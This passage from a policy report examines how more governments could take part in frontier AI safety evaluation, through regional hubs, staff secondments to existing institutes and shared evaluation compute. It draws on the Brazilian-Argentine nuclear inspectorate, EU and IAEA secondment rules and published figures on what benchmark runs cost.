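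Latin America appears to have no comparable government plan. Its nearest equivalent is the work of ITS Rio, a Brazilian research institute that helped found the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI in February 2026. The network links research and civil society organisations in Asia, Africa and Latin America. ITS Rio is working on evaluation methods, focusing on how AI affects labour markets. Other members are building multilingual benchmarks and assessing AI tools for health workers. Governments could use this work, but they do not own the network. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, another founding partner, warned at the launch that several AI safety networks were starting at once and should coordinate rather than compete.

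### The argument that tests built elsewhere miss severe harm

Regional hubs make the most sense if tests designed in London or Washington overlook serious dangers elsewhere. In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests overlook risks of mass deaths and economic collapse, as well as the more familiar problems of bias and poor translation.

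Ireri and colleagues begin with the threshold for severe harm. OpenAI and Anthropic have defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6% of Britain's annual output but about 150% of Kenya's, so an event could ruin Kenya's economy without meeting the developers' financial threshold. Ireri and colleagues set their financial threshold at 5% of a country's GDP, which is $6.5 billion for Kenya and about $41 million for São Tomé and Príncipe, Africa's smallest economy. For physical harm, they keep the threshold of thousands killed or gravely injured, normally over a period of months, and add a second threshold of hundreds killed or gravely injured within weeks.

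They then divide a risk into hazard, vulnerability and exposure. The hazard is the source of danger, such as a model that gives bad advice. Vulnerability is a weakness that lets the hazard cause harm, and exposure is how much contact people and systems have with the hazard. A laboratory test mostly measures the hazard, so a model can pass the test and still be much more dangerous in one country than in another. To count as a severe AI risk, the harm must also come on suddenly and be harm that would not have happened without the AI system.

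One historical example is the World Health Organization's malaria eradication programme, which began in 1955 and used much the same strategy around the world, based on sustained spraying. The programme succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa. The hazard was the same everywhere, but many African health systems were too weak to treat existing cases while the money went to eradication.

Clinics are the main modern case for regional evaluation hubs. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. The tools are meant to support clinical decisions and ease staff shortages. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, below the World Health Organization's threshold of 4.45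 for universal coverage, so a nurse who reads a model's advice may have no doctor nearby to question it. Because only about 1% of the world's health data comes from African countries, a model that does well in a test may have learned mostly from patients with different illnesses.

Ireri and colleagues do not estimate how many people could die this way, but two extra deaths in each of 1,000 clinics over several months would total 2,000, enough to reach their threshold. Few clinics would notice two extra deaths. A test that graded the model's answers to medical exam questions might not detect the problem either, if the deaths came from what staff did when the connection failed halfway through a consultation.

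This is a good reason to run such tests, but Ireri and colleagues have not run any, so they can't say how often African conditions would change the verdict on a model. The Network's language exercise found only moderate gaps between English and other languages, but it did not cover power cuts, staff shortages or failures that spread from one service to others, which matter more to the argument.

Ireri and colleagues also looked for ways a model might pursue the wrong goals only in Africa, and found none. Because developers use the same training methods and model designs everywhere, the researchers expect African conditions to expose general faults rather than create new ones. This makes African tests valuable to the rest of the world, but evaluators elsewhere could run them too, which weakens the case for a separate institute.

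Writing the tests is harder from outside the region. Ireri and colleagues suggest splitting up the task of estimating a risk. AI specialists, who could be anywhere, would judge what a model can do. African public health officials, biosecurity specialists and conflict analysts would judge what would happen if someone used it locally. A hub could employ the African experts, who would not need access to the model's internals.

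### What 20 states would pay

Existing institutes' budgets give a rough idea of what a regional hub would cost. The American centre is allocated $10 million a year, and Britain's institute has about $80 million. Canada launched its institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or roughly US$7 million a year. A new hub would probably start near the lower end of this range.

If 20 states each ran their own institute at $10 million a year, they would spend $200 million a year in total. An equal share of one institute's budget would be $500,000, but each state would pay more than that for a shared hub because the hub would have to repeat some of its work for each country.

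Let *F* be the yearly spending that serves all members at once, *v* the spending that the hub repeats for each member, and *n* the number of members. With equal shares, each state pays *F/n + v*, so adding members reduces only *F/n*. If 30% of the $10 million is local work, *F* is $7 million and *v* is $3 million, and each of the 20 states pays $3.35 million. If every four neighbours can share the same local work, the cost falls to $1.1 million each. The 30% share and the groups of four are guesses, but the saving depends on both.

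| Arrangement for 20 states | Total a year, based on a $10 million institute | Each state's share | Each state's share, based on an $80 million institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 separate institutes | $200 million | $10 million | $80 million |
| One hub, all work shared | $10 million | $0.5 million | $4 million |
| One hub, 30% of the work repeated for every state | $67 million | $3.35 million | $26.8 million |
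| One hub, 30% of the work repeated for every four neighbours | $22 million | $1.1 million | $8.8 million |

Any 20 states could share testing software, managers and a secure building. Neighbouring states can also share annotators and local specialists, which accounts for most of the extra saving in the last row.

Pooling does not reduce every cost, and human review is the clearest example. Segun and colleagues want test sets in more than 25 African languages. Testing two models in 25 languages at the scale of the Network's language exercise would produce about 35,000 answers, and people would have to check many of them. More member states would usually mean more languages, and each added language would raise the cost of computing power as well as review.

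Each government would also need a few officials of its own who could understand the hub's findings and act on them, for instance by changing a contract or warning hospitals. Without these officials, a government would be paying for results it couldn't use.

Most of the 20 states would never build a national institute, so the $200 million comparison overstates the hub's savings. Many finance ministries would choose between paying a million dollars or more and paying nothing. Equal shares are also unrealistic. If members paid in proportion to GDP, Kenya would pay about $158 for every dollar from São Tomé and Príncipe. A few large members or foreign donors would probably cover most of the budget, and they might expect to set the priorities. Foreign money already supports some of this research. The British government and a Canadian development agency funded one contributor's work on the paper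 by Ireri and colleagues.

### Testing only what is already public

The main objection to hubs is that none of the proposals includes access to unreleased models. Developers grant access voluntarily, as Orembo acknowledges, and even Britain's institute has lost it for a time, so a new hub in Nairobi or Kuala Lumpur could not count on it. The hub would begin with models that anyone can buy or download, and would usually have to test the commercial ones with their safeguards switched on.

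Orembo answers that many harms depend on where and how people use a model. She distinguishes model risks, such as help with biological weapons, from deployment risks, which arise when an institution uses a system. Her examples include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers and medical translation that fails in an untested language. The UN's scientific panel on AI has highlighted machine translations that rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A hub could find failures like these in a released model. A health ministry needs to know about them before it signs a contract, which may be months after the model's release.

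This answer is weaker for deliberate misuse, because a fraud ring can start using a new model on the day it comes out. If a hub found a weakness a month later, the developer could still fix a model that runs on its own servers, but it could not recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

A hub could avoid part of this problem by writing tests for an institute that does have early access to models. Kenya has already contributed ten fraud tasks to a joint exercise, and both sides could use Inspect, the British institute's open-source testing software, as a common format. The hub could then learn how an unreleased model responds to requests for help with fraud in Kiswahili without having access to the model itself. It would have to trust the institute to run the tests properly and report the results, and the developer would have to allow the institute to share them.

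Institutes outside the United States did not get early access to Mythos 5.1 despite their experience, which is discouraging for any supporters who hope that good work on public models will eventually earn a hub early access. The EU's AI Office has a legal power to evaluate general-purpose models, but that power does not clearly extend to models not yet on the market. ASEAN's network has no such power, and none of the African plans includes one.

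### A regional inspectorate that a global one accepted

Latin America has a useful precedent for an AI hub in nuclear energy, though it may not have a plan for one. In 1991 Brazil and Argentina were outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and both had uranium enrichment plants that the IAEA did not inspect. That July they agreed to create a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, headquartered in Rio de Janeiro.

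Brazil and Argentina control the agency equally, and each appoints two of its four commissioners. The agency has a small permanent staff and borrows specialists from both countries for inspections. It sends Brazilians to Argentine sites and Argentines to Brazilian ones, so the inspectors at each site are the people with the strongest reason to look carefully.

In December 1991 the two states and their new agency signed an agreement with the IAEA, which came into force in 1994. The IAEA still reaches its own conclusions, but it coordinates with the regional agency to avoid duplicating work. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control nuclear exports, changed its rules to accept, for the time being, a regional arrangement of this kind in place of the stricter inspection agreement it otherwise requires from buyers of enrichment technology.

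The deal also gave the IAEA access to plants it had not been able to inspect. An AI hub would have less access to offer at first. Brazil and Argentina could open their plants because they controlled them, but the likely members of an African or Southeast Asian hub do not control the companies that build most frontier models. The Brazilian-Argentine agency also had only two members, both with established nuclear programmes and plenty of specialists to lend, whereas only a few members of a 20-state hub would have any evaluators.

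Governments in a regional hub control their own hospitals, schools and tax offices. They could write into their purchase contracts a right for the hub to examine any AI system they buy. Evaluators from Ghana and Kenya, for example, could examine the systems in each other's clinics without needing a developer to hand over an unreleased model. After a few years, the hub would have detailed evidence of how frontier models perform in clinics with unreliable power and too few nurses. Institutes with early access to models would find that evidence hard to collect themselves, so they would have a practical reason to work with the hub.

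## Seconding staff to institutes that already have access

A regional hub could take years to collect the evidence other institutes want. A government that wants to take part sooner could second one of its employees, usually for a year or two, to an institute that already tests frontier models. No state would have to create a new body, and no developer would have to give its model to another organisation, because the employee would use the host's existing access.

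The main benefit of a secondment is the skill the visitor gains. UK AISI has published its general method, but someone who has only read it wouldn't know when to stop adjusting a model's instructions and conclude that the model can't do a task. People mostly learn this by working beside someone more experienced. After working on a few evaluations, the visitor could train colleagues at home.

Secondment could also help institutes agree on methods. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes how an international AI agency could grow out of cooperation between national institutes. He argues that if institutes agree on the steps for a kind of evaluation and follow them at home, those steps become a standard. Staff who have followed the steps at one institute can take them to the next. Belfield also expects companies not to want to provide access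 in many different ways, and with secondment they would keep dealing with the same institute.

### Agreements and vacancies

The 2024 agreement between Britain and the United States is more tentative about staff exchanges than AISI's phrase "expert talent transfers" suggests. According to the UK government's published summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes intend only to "explore personnel exchanges". The US Department of Commerce left out "explore" in its announcement, *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, and listed "expert personnel exchanges" among the ways the institutes would build shared capabilities.

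Britain signed a similar agreement with Australia in May 2026, which will "open the door to staff exchanges", according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists shared information, joint research and support for the Network, but not exchanges. Neither announcement gives a number of posts or a start date. Australia was then still setting up its institute, so it had a lot to learn from Britain but probably few staff to spare.

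Both agreements are between countries that already had an institute or were building one. Exchanges between these countries would strengthen their institutes without bringing in any government that lacks one.

The EU's AI Office has gone further by recruiting secondees through an established programme. When the Office opened, the European Commission (2024) asked governments to put forward 20 national experts: six technology specialists, seven lawyers and seven policy specialists. They would stay for one year at first, with extensions of up to four. In a notice for one of the policy roles, the European Commission (2024) offered secondees a part in supervising general-purpose models. But only six of the 20 posts were technical, so a government that sent someone was more likely to get back an experienced regulator than an evaluator.

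Later vacancies have varied in how closely they relate to testing. The European Commission's *Vacancy notice for a post of seconded national expert* (2025) offers a two-year post at the Office, but the job is mostly about getting industry and public services to use AI. The Commission had already advertised the same post with a deadline of 25 November 2025, so perhaps it had trouble finding someone. In a 2026 notice closer to testing, the Commission sought a secondee to work on cybersecurity and technical aspects of the AI Act, especially for general-purpose models.

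### Terms of a posting

The European Commission and the IAEA have borrowed government staff for decades, and their rules cover most of what an AI institute would have to settle. The Commission's terms are in its *Commission Decision of 12.11.2008 laying down rules on the secondment* (2008). The IAEA uses "cost-free experts", whose governments pay for them. The IAEA's *Cost-free experts* describes three types. Only type A experts can see confidential information about nuclear safeguards, so they are the closest match for someone who would handle an unreleased model.

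| Term | Commission's seconded national expert | IAEA's type A cost-free expert |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The home employer pays the salary, and the Commission usually adds allowances | The donor state pays for everything |
| Length | Six months to two years at first, normally four years at most, six in exceptional cases | One to two years at first, seven years at most |
| Role | Assists Commission staff and cannot hold a middle or senior management post | Cannot manage, supervise, make policy or decisions, or represent the agency |
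| Sensitive work | Needs security clearance before starting if the department requires it | Can see confidential safeguards information |

Before a posting to the Commission begins, the secondee and the home employer must confirm in writing that they know of no conflict of interest. During the posting, the secondee may not take instructions from any government or, without authorisation, disclose information that isn't already public. The Commission owns the work the secondee does there. A secondee who wants to publish something about that work has to tell the head of unit, and the Commission has 30 working days to object. The duty of discretion continues after the posting ends.

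An AI institute would need further rules, because much of its sensitive information belongs to the developer. The UK-US agreement makes information-sharing subject to contracts as well as national law. A secondee at UK AISI would therefore owe confidentiality to the host and, through the host's contracts, to the company. UK AISI could add the secondee to a project's list of named staff if the developer agreed. Otherwise, it could assign them to work on public models, where most of the same skills apply.

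A workable rule would let secondees share methods, but not findings, with colleagues at home. They could explain how to write a task, set up the testing software or check a judge model's scores against human ones. The model's results, the company's secrets and the most dangerous test questions would stay with the host institute.

That rule would be hard to follow in an emergency. Suppose a secondee from Ghana saw an unreleased model break into software that Ghana's hospitals use. Staying silent would leave the hospitals exposed, but warning the Ghanaian government could end the posting and damage the host's relationship with the developer. The secondment agreement should therefore name someone at the host who can approve an urgent warning within a day or so, and the developer should agree to this before the secondee arrives.

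### Whose side a secondee is on

A host might worry that a seconded official will work for the government that still pays their salary. Suvarierol and van den Berg describe this double role at the European Commission, where secondees owe loyalty to the EU but remain national civil servants.

Trondal, Murdoch and Geys (2015), in *National officials working for the Commission display a surprising amount of independence*, tested the worry with a survey. In early 2011 they contacted all 1,098 of the Commission's seconded experts and based their study on about 400 of them. They asked how far the secondees felt they represented the Commission in their daily work, and how far they felt they represented their own government. They also asked how much the secondees emphasised the interests of each when making a proposal. On both measures, the secondees leaned towards the Commission.

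Secondees who felt that the Commission treated them like permanent staff behaved more like permanent staff. This treatment mattered more than whether they planned to return to their old employer. The researchers had also expected those who planned to return to protect that employer's interests, since their careers depended on it, but found only weak support for this.

This is encouraging, but the officials were describing themselves, and people rarely admit to misplaced loyalties in a survey. The result also varied between countries. Murdoch, Trondal and Geys (2016), in *Representative bureaucracy and seconded national government officials in the European Commission*, found that secondees from countries that favoured stronger national powers were more likely to see themselves as representatives of their home government. An AI institute might have more secondees who see themselves this way,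 because they could come from states that share no law and have competing AI industries.

The host would also find it harder to treat secondees as equals. A secondee who has to leave the room whenever colleagues discuss a particular model will feel like an outsider and, on the Commission's evidence, may start to act like one. A host that fears divided loyalty could make the problem worse by restricting secondees too heavily.

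The survey is less reassuring for the sending government, because a secondee who identifies with the host will probably do good work there but won't press for the tests that the home government wants.

### Who gets sent, and who gets refused

The Commission and the IAEA both borrow staff mainly to fill gaps in their own expertise. SSTS's *Cost-Free Experts* (2004), a policy document for the US programme that supports IAEA safeguards, explains that the agency needs these experts for tasks it lacks the staff to do. The programme had sponsored more than 170 experts since 1977, or about six a year, and found many through the US national laboratories. A state without such laboratories has fewer people to offer, and under type A rules it must also pay their full cost.

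This kind of influence can be hard to see from outside. The IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* counts professional staff by nationality, but only those on the regular budget, so it presumably leaves out experts paid by donor states. An AI institute that takes secondees should publish how many it has and which governments sent them.

A secondment scheme meant to involve more governments would have to take people who still have a lot to learn. The European Commission has a separate category, the "national expert in professional training", for officials who come to learn its methods. AI institutes could run a training track too, but they would have less reason to fund it than to recruit people with skills the institutes lack. The best candidates from newcomer countries might be those who can offer something in return. A Kenyan fraud investigator who speaks Kiswahili could teach UK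 AISI about mobile money scams while learning how to test AI agents.

Governments would probably control who applied. The European Commission, for example, accepted applications for its 20 AI Office posts only through countries' official representations in Brussels. This helps with vetting, but it also lets a ministry put forward a generalist it trusts instead of an engineer who would learn more but is harder to work with.

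The developer or its home government might also object to an individual, and the IAEA's experience with inspectors shows how damaging this can be. States may reject particular inspectors (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*), and in September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several at once. Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, described them as among the agency's most experienced experts, with unique knowledge of enrichment technology. In World Nuclear News' *Iran withdraws further IAEA inspector designations*, he said that this and an earlier withdrawal had removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran. The agency's board took no action at its November meeting.

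Unlike inspectors, secondees would not be checking up on a state, so a developer has less reason to keep out the most capable secondees. But an unlimited right to refuse would still let a company or government accept secondment in principle and block it one person at a time. A better agreement would require reasons for each refusal and let the sending government propose a replacement. It could also limit the number of refusals per year.

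### Posts inside AI companies

In September 2026 several AI companies called for a more ambitious arrangement, in which outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). These evaluators could test a company's finished models and also examine how it trains, supervises and releases them.

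More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets five conditions:

- Evaluators must be independent of the companies and keep full editorial control. They cannot have other significant business with the companies or accept payment that depends on their findings.
- Each company should take in several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
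- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The company may redact sensitive material, but only for a limited time. Evaluators should also be able to speak directly to its board.
- Companies must not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering results, and evaluators need funding that would survive a dispute.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, with exceptions for customers' data.

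The letter is about independent organisations and doesn't mention government secondees, but its conditions can help test whether secondees could fill such posts. A state salary would protect a secondee from financial pressure by the company. Governments could also supply expertise that evaluation organisations lack, such as knowledge of a country's languages or health system.

Independence is more complicated. A government that buys a lot of software from a developer arguably has "other significant commercial business" with it. A ministry hoping for a new data centre might not welcome a critical report from its own employee. The letter's protections cover retaliation by the company, but not by the evaluator's employer. Many governments would also be uncomfortable publishing everything their secondee found.

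Access would probably be the hardest condition to meet, because the developer would have to let a foreign government's employee see roughly what its own senior safety staff see. This is asking for much more than a place on one UK AISI project, and it carries a greater insider risk.

A posting to an independent evaluation organisation looks more realistic. The organisation would negotiate access and control the final report, and the secondee would join its team for a particular set of tests. The home government would gain experience of work inside a developer without sending an official to represent it there, but it would have less say over the tests than if it had sent its own team.

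### Getting people home, and giving them a voice

Skilled staff may not come back. Secondees to the European Commission remain employed by their home employer throughout, so they have a job to return to, but this does not guarantee that they will return. The Commission's rules also allow for it to hire a secondee when the posting ends. AI companies would also want to hire an evaluator with two years' experience of frontier models, and they can offer far more than most ministries.

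Loyalty to the host may be a smaller obstacle than pay. *Tensions of governance in the European Commission*, based on surveys and interviews with current and former secondees, found that secondment "scarcely creates enduring supranational loyalties". A government could ask secondees to return for two years or repay part of the cost, but they are more likely to stay if they have evaluation work to do. If the ministry has no budget for running tests, returning experts will probably leave or forget much of what they learned. Small institutes also take a risk by sending anyone, because one with four evaluators loses a quarter of its capacity during the posting.

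Even a secondee who returns can't represent their home institution's views while abroad. Secondees to the European Commission may not take instructions from home, and type A experts at the IAEA cannot make policy. The EU separately gets outside opinion from a panel of 60 scientists who help assess risks from general-purpose models. According to CADE's *EU seeks experts for new scientific panel to oversee AI Act implementation*, they serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms, so they don't speak for governments either.

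A sending government that wants influence would therefore need to negotiate for it separately. The secondment agreement could let the home institute submit, say, ten tasks a year and require the host to explain in writing if it declined to run any of them. The secondee could help adapt the tasks to the host's software, but the home institute would make the request.

The most serious objection to this design is that nationality rules exclude many of the governments it is meant to help. The AI Office post advertised in December 2025 was open only to EU member states. The Commission's general rules also admit nationals of Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland and of some countries negotiating to join the EU. An evaluator from Kenya or Brazil would need a senior official to waive the nationality requirement. The US government's June 2026 order on foreign nationals may also prevent a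 willing host from offering access to an American model. Secondees from those countries could still learn a great deal from working on open-weight models, but they would not get the early access that makes these institutes worth visiting.

### Cost per posting

The Commission's allowances give a rough price for a posting. Cedefop's *Adjustment of subsistence allowances for SNEs* lists the 2026 rates under the Commission's rules as €180.65 a day, plus a monthly amount that rises with distance to €1,019.33 for someone from more than 2,000 km away. The daily allowance comes to about €66,000 if the host pays it all year. The highest monthly rate adds about €12,000, for a total of about €78,000 a year or €156,000 for two years. At these rates, the AI Office's 20 original posts would cost between €1.3 million and €1.6 million a year in allowances.

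The home government pays the salary on top. If that is €100,000 a year, which is only a guess, a posting costs about €178,000 a year in total. That is roughly 2% of the American centre's budget and about a fifth of what each state would pay for the cheaper version of a 20-state regional hub. It is still a lot for a low-income country to spend on one official, and under IAEA-style terms the country would have to pay all of it. A fund for travel and allowances would make it easier for such countries to take part.

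The host institute also has to spend staff time vetting each secondee, arranging access and checking their work. The person best able to supervise is usually one of the institute's few senior evaluators. If each secondee needs half a day of that person's time a week, ten secondees would fill the whole working week. An institute might therefore accept only two or three at a time, even if their governments paid for everything else.

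## Shared computing power for evaluation

An evaluator returning from a secondment still needs computing power to run tests. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found that Kenya's institute had a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but they found no public record of it having its own computing power. In the Network's agent exercise, Singapore's institute ran Kenya's ten fraud tasks on Kenya's behalf.

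A common pool of evaluation compute would let such an institute choose its own tests without having to persuade a host to add a task. It could also repeat a test whenever a developer updated the model.

Some researchers already have tests they would like to run. A group in Kenya criticised HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, for neglecting tropical diseases and relying on expert opinion rather than stronger evidence. The group proposed an alternative based on clinical guidelines but did not run it. Adan and colleagues could not tell whether the group had looked for the resources to run it, but a shared pool would have given them somewhere to apply.

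The equipment is also unevenly spread. Dias's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* cites a study that found that 75% of the world's clusters of AI processors were in the United States. Only 33 countries had data centres able to train or run AI models. An institute without a data centre at home can rent processors abroad if it has the money.

### What a test run costs

Evaluating a model takes more computing power than running the model alone. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, needs a simulated caller, the assistant and another model to grade the conversation. Each assistant goes through 1,875 conversations of about four to five minutes, or at least 125 hours in total. Published prices also tend to cover only one run of a test, but, as *EarlyEval* (2026) notes, teams repeat their tests after each change to the instructions, the surrounding software or the model.

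The largest part of an evaluation's cost depends on how the tester accesses the model. With a closed model, the tester pays the developer for each token the model reads or writes. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, shows the range of prices by comparing two older models. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40.

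Simple question tests are cheap even at Opus 4.1's higher price. At 500 tokens per answer, generating the roughly 1,400 answers for one language in the Network's language exercise would cost about $53.

With an open-weight model, the tester usually rents processors by the hour and pays for them even when they sit idle. HELM, a large set of question tests from 2022, took between 540 and 4,200 processor-hours for each open model, according to a Hugging Face article. At the article's rate of $2.50 an hour for an H100, a high-end Nvidia processor, those hours would cost $1,350 to $10,500, though the original tests ran on older hardware. The tester also needs an engineer to keep the model running, but can examine the model's internals, and no developer sees the questions.

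Long agent tasks are the most expensive because the model takes many steps and keeps rereading its earlier work. One run of GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, cost between $7.80 and $2,829, depending on the model and the software around it. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers, cost about $9,500 with grading.

Repeating the tests multiplies these costs. Researchers spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine agent benchmarks once, and Hugging Face estimates that running them eight times would cost about $320,000. Repeats matter because agents perform inconsistently. In one well-known case, an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight attempts.

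Testers can save some of this money. They can shrink question tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order, but they can shrink agent tests by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) reports a larger saving from testing in stages, where testers try every agent on a few tasks, drop the weakest agents and spend the rest of the budget on the others. On a software benchmark, this method met the researchers' target for choosing an agent while using 6.6% of the full spending. A safety institute would save less, because it usually wants to know the most that one model can do. It can't drop the tasks on which the model looks weak, since a single rare success on them may be the important finding.

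### A test with a published bill

In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published an unusually complete account of the costs of running an evaluation. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, in which the model must submit a proof or disproof that a computer can check. Although this is not a safety test, an agent that works for hours on a proof runs up costs in much the same way as one that works for hours on breaking into a network.

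Each model got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 per attempt, so a full run of 68 problems could cost at most $20,400. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets, and it solved three more. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about 11 times the maximum for a full run under the original limit.

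An institute that could afford only the capped run would have reported two solutions and missed the other three. Every solution to those three problems cost more than $300, so the capped run probably missed them because of its low limit. A low limit on a hacking test could hide a dangerous capability in the same way.

The $20,400 also understates what the capped run cost. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom metered Astra's spending at an older model's rates because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices. The true prices were about twice as high, so attempts that hit the $300 limit had cost $545 to $572, which puts the whole run at roughly $36,000 to $38,000. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the score by counting only solutions that cost $300 or less at the true prices. A small institute that made the same guess about an unreleased model could use up most of a year's allowance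 in one run.

The cost of testing the newest models is also rising quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of running benchmarks in science, mathematics and software between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost of running the best model available rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because newer models were larger and did more reasoning before answering, but the cost of reaching any given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year.

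If the Erdős test followed these trends, a capped run that cost $20,400 this year would cost between $61,200 and $367,200 next year on the best new model, while matching this year's performance would cost about $2,000 to $4,100. The higher figures are tentative because the trend for the best models is based on five to seven models per benchmark. The average cost of running the software benchmark across all models stayed roughly flat.

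A pool with a fixed budget would therefore buy fewer tests of the newest models each year and more tests of cheaper ones. That may suit a health ministry whose clinics use last year's model, but it would be a serious problem for an institute that wants to know what criminals can do with the newest models.

### Credits, supercomputers and remote facilities

The simplest pool would hand out cloud credits. An institute could start within days, using the credits to query closed models or rent processors for open ones. However, Adan and colleagues examined the terms of credit programmes that African researchers had used and found none with long-term access that renewed automatically. Researchers had to reapply for each project or batch of credit. None of the commercial programmes disclosed its rules on what researchers could publish. A pool could negotiate better terms for all its members at once,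 and it could buy from several companies so that no single company could shut down a test.

Governments could also contribute time on public supercomputers. LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, is a useful model. The EU paid for about half of it and allocates the same share of its computing time, while a group of European countries divides the rest roughly according to what each paid. An evaluation pool could reserve some of its time for states that paid nothing.

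Supercomputers suit large, planned studies of open-weight models, such as a test of one model in 25 languages. They are less suitable for urgent work because users often wait months for an allocation and then queue for a slot. Many machines also limit how long a job can run. Developers of closed models are unlikely to copy their most valuable software onto a machine that hundreds of research groups share.

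A secure remote facility would let testers run their code on a model without moving the model. The Luxembourg Income Study does something similar with household surveys. Researchers send in a program and get statistics back, but never see the individual records.

For AI, an institute in Nairobi would write its tasks in a standard format and test them on an open-weight model. It would then send them to the facility, where staff would check the code for anything that might copy the model being evaluated or attack the system. The facility would run the tasks on a machine with no internet connection, and staff would check the output before sending it to Nairobi.

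Parts of this already exist. Adamczewski and Bloom built their agent with Inspect, the British institute's software. They ran their test in two sealed containers, which are isolated software environments without network access. The model worked in one container, a program checked its proofs in the other, and only the text of a proposed proof could pass between them.

A remote facility is the only one of the three forms designed to let a distant institute test an unreleased model or examine a closed model's internals. It is also the most awkward to use. Elicitation would be slow if staff had to clear every transcript before the tester could read it. The operator could see the tasks unless specialised hardware concealed them. The operator could also withhold an embarrassing result on security grounds, so an independent reviewer should be able to examine anything withheld. The developer would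 still have to agree to put its model in the facility.

### What African projects have used

Adan and colleagues surveyed 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Many used very little computing power, but few could be sure of keeping access to it.

| Project | What it tested | Computing power | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunbird AI (Uganda) | Speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu | About 20 hours on high-end processors | Hewlett Foundation grant |
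| Lelapa AI (South Africa) | Its own small language model | Eight high-end processors | Free Microsoft credits, which Microsoft could withdraw |
| SAfriSenti (South Africa) | Detecting sentiment in tweets in five languages | University computers and paid cloud services | No dedicated funding |
| IrokoBench (several African countries) | Language models in 17 African languages | Credits and grants from five sources | Each short-term, with a separate application |
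| University of Barcelona study | Reading fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries | One consumer graphics card | All computing took place in Spain |

Sunbird's 20 hours of computing would have cost about $50 at $2.50 an hour. Lelapa used its eight processors to train its model as well as test it. The IrokoBench team relied on Oracle, OpenAI, Google, Cohere's research arm and the Lacuna Fund, which pays for data sets. None of the African-led benchmarking projects documented any computing power beyond the current project, which they would need to test the next generation of models.

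The Barcelona study shows that a lack of hardware is not always what limits participation in research. Hospitals in Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Malawi and Uganda supplied scans from 120 patients, and researchers in Spain designed the study and did the analysis. One ordinary graphics card was enough for the computing. More processors would not have given the hospitals a larger part in the work, because they lacked expertise, institutional support and authority over the study.

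These projects mostly tested smaller models or used fairly simple tasks, so their costs are a poor guide to the cost of frontier agent tests. But they show that a few thousand dollars, available every year without a new application, could support a lot of useful language testing.

### Whether money is the main obstacle

Hugging Face claims that AI safety institutes now run out of money before they reach the limits of their technical ability. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), evaluators said that computing costs were becoming prohibitive, but also that developers sometimes gave them days with a model instead of weeks. Several testers often had to share one rate-limited connection.

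A larger budget wouldn't help much with either problem. In the Erdős test, each attempt could take up to 72 hours of working time, so 68 attempts made one after another could take 204 days. An institute with a week to test a model has to run many attempts at once, and a cap on the connection can prevent that no matter how much credit the institute has.

Lawrence Chan, who used to work at the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that the testing windows were short, the connections limited and the benchmarks expensive because developers give access voluntarily. Evaluators, he said, "have to stay on their good side". He is probably right about the testing windows and connections, but he is less convincing on cost, since a long agent test would be expensive even if the law required developers to cooperate.

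The Erdős problems also show how much the choice of model matters. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many came from a batch of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI produced with a model it had not released. Epoch had spent over $220,000 on a pre-release version of Astra and solved five. OpenAI may have spent far more, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of spending from the effect of access to a particular model. But no pool could have bought outsiders time on the unreleased model without OpenAI's consent.

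Some kinds of test are limited more by staff than by computing power. If an annotator needed three minutes for each of the 1,400 answers in the language exercise, reading them would take 70 hours for one language, while generating them would cost $53. A grant that covered only computing power would then pay for the cheapest part of the work and leave the annotator's time unfunded.

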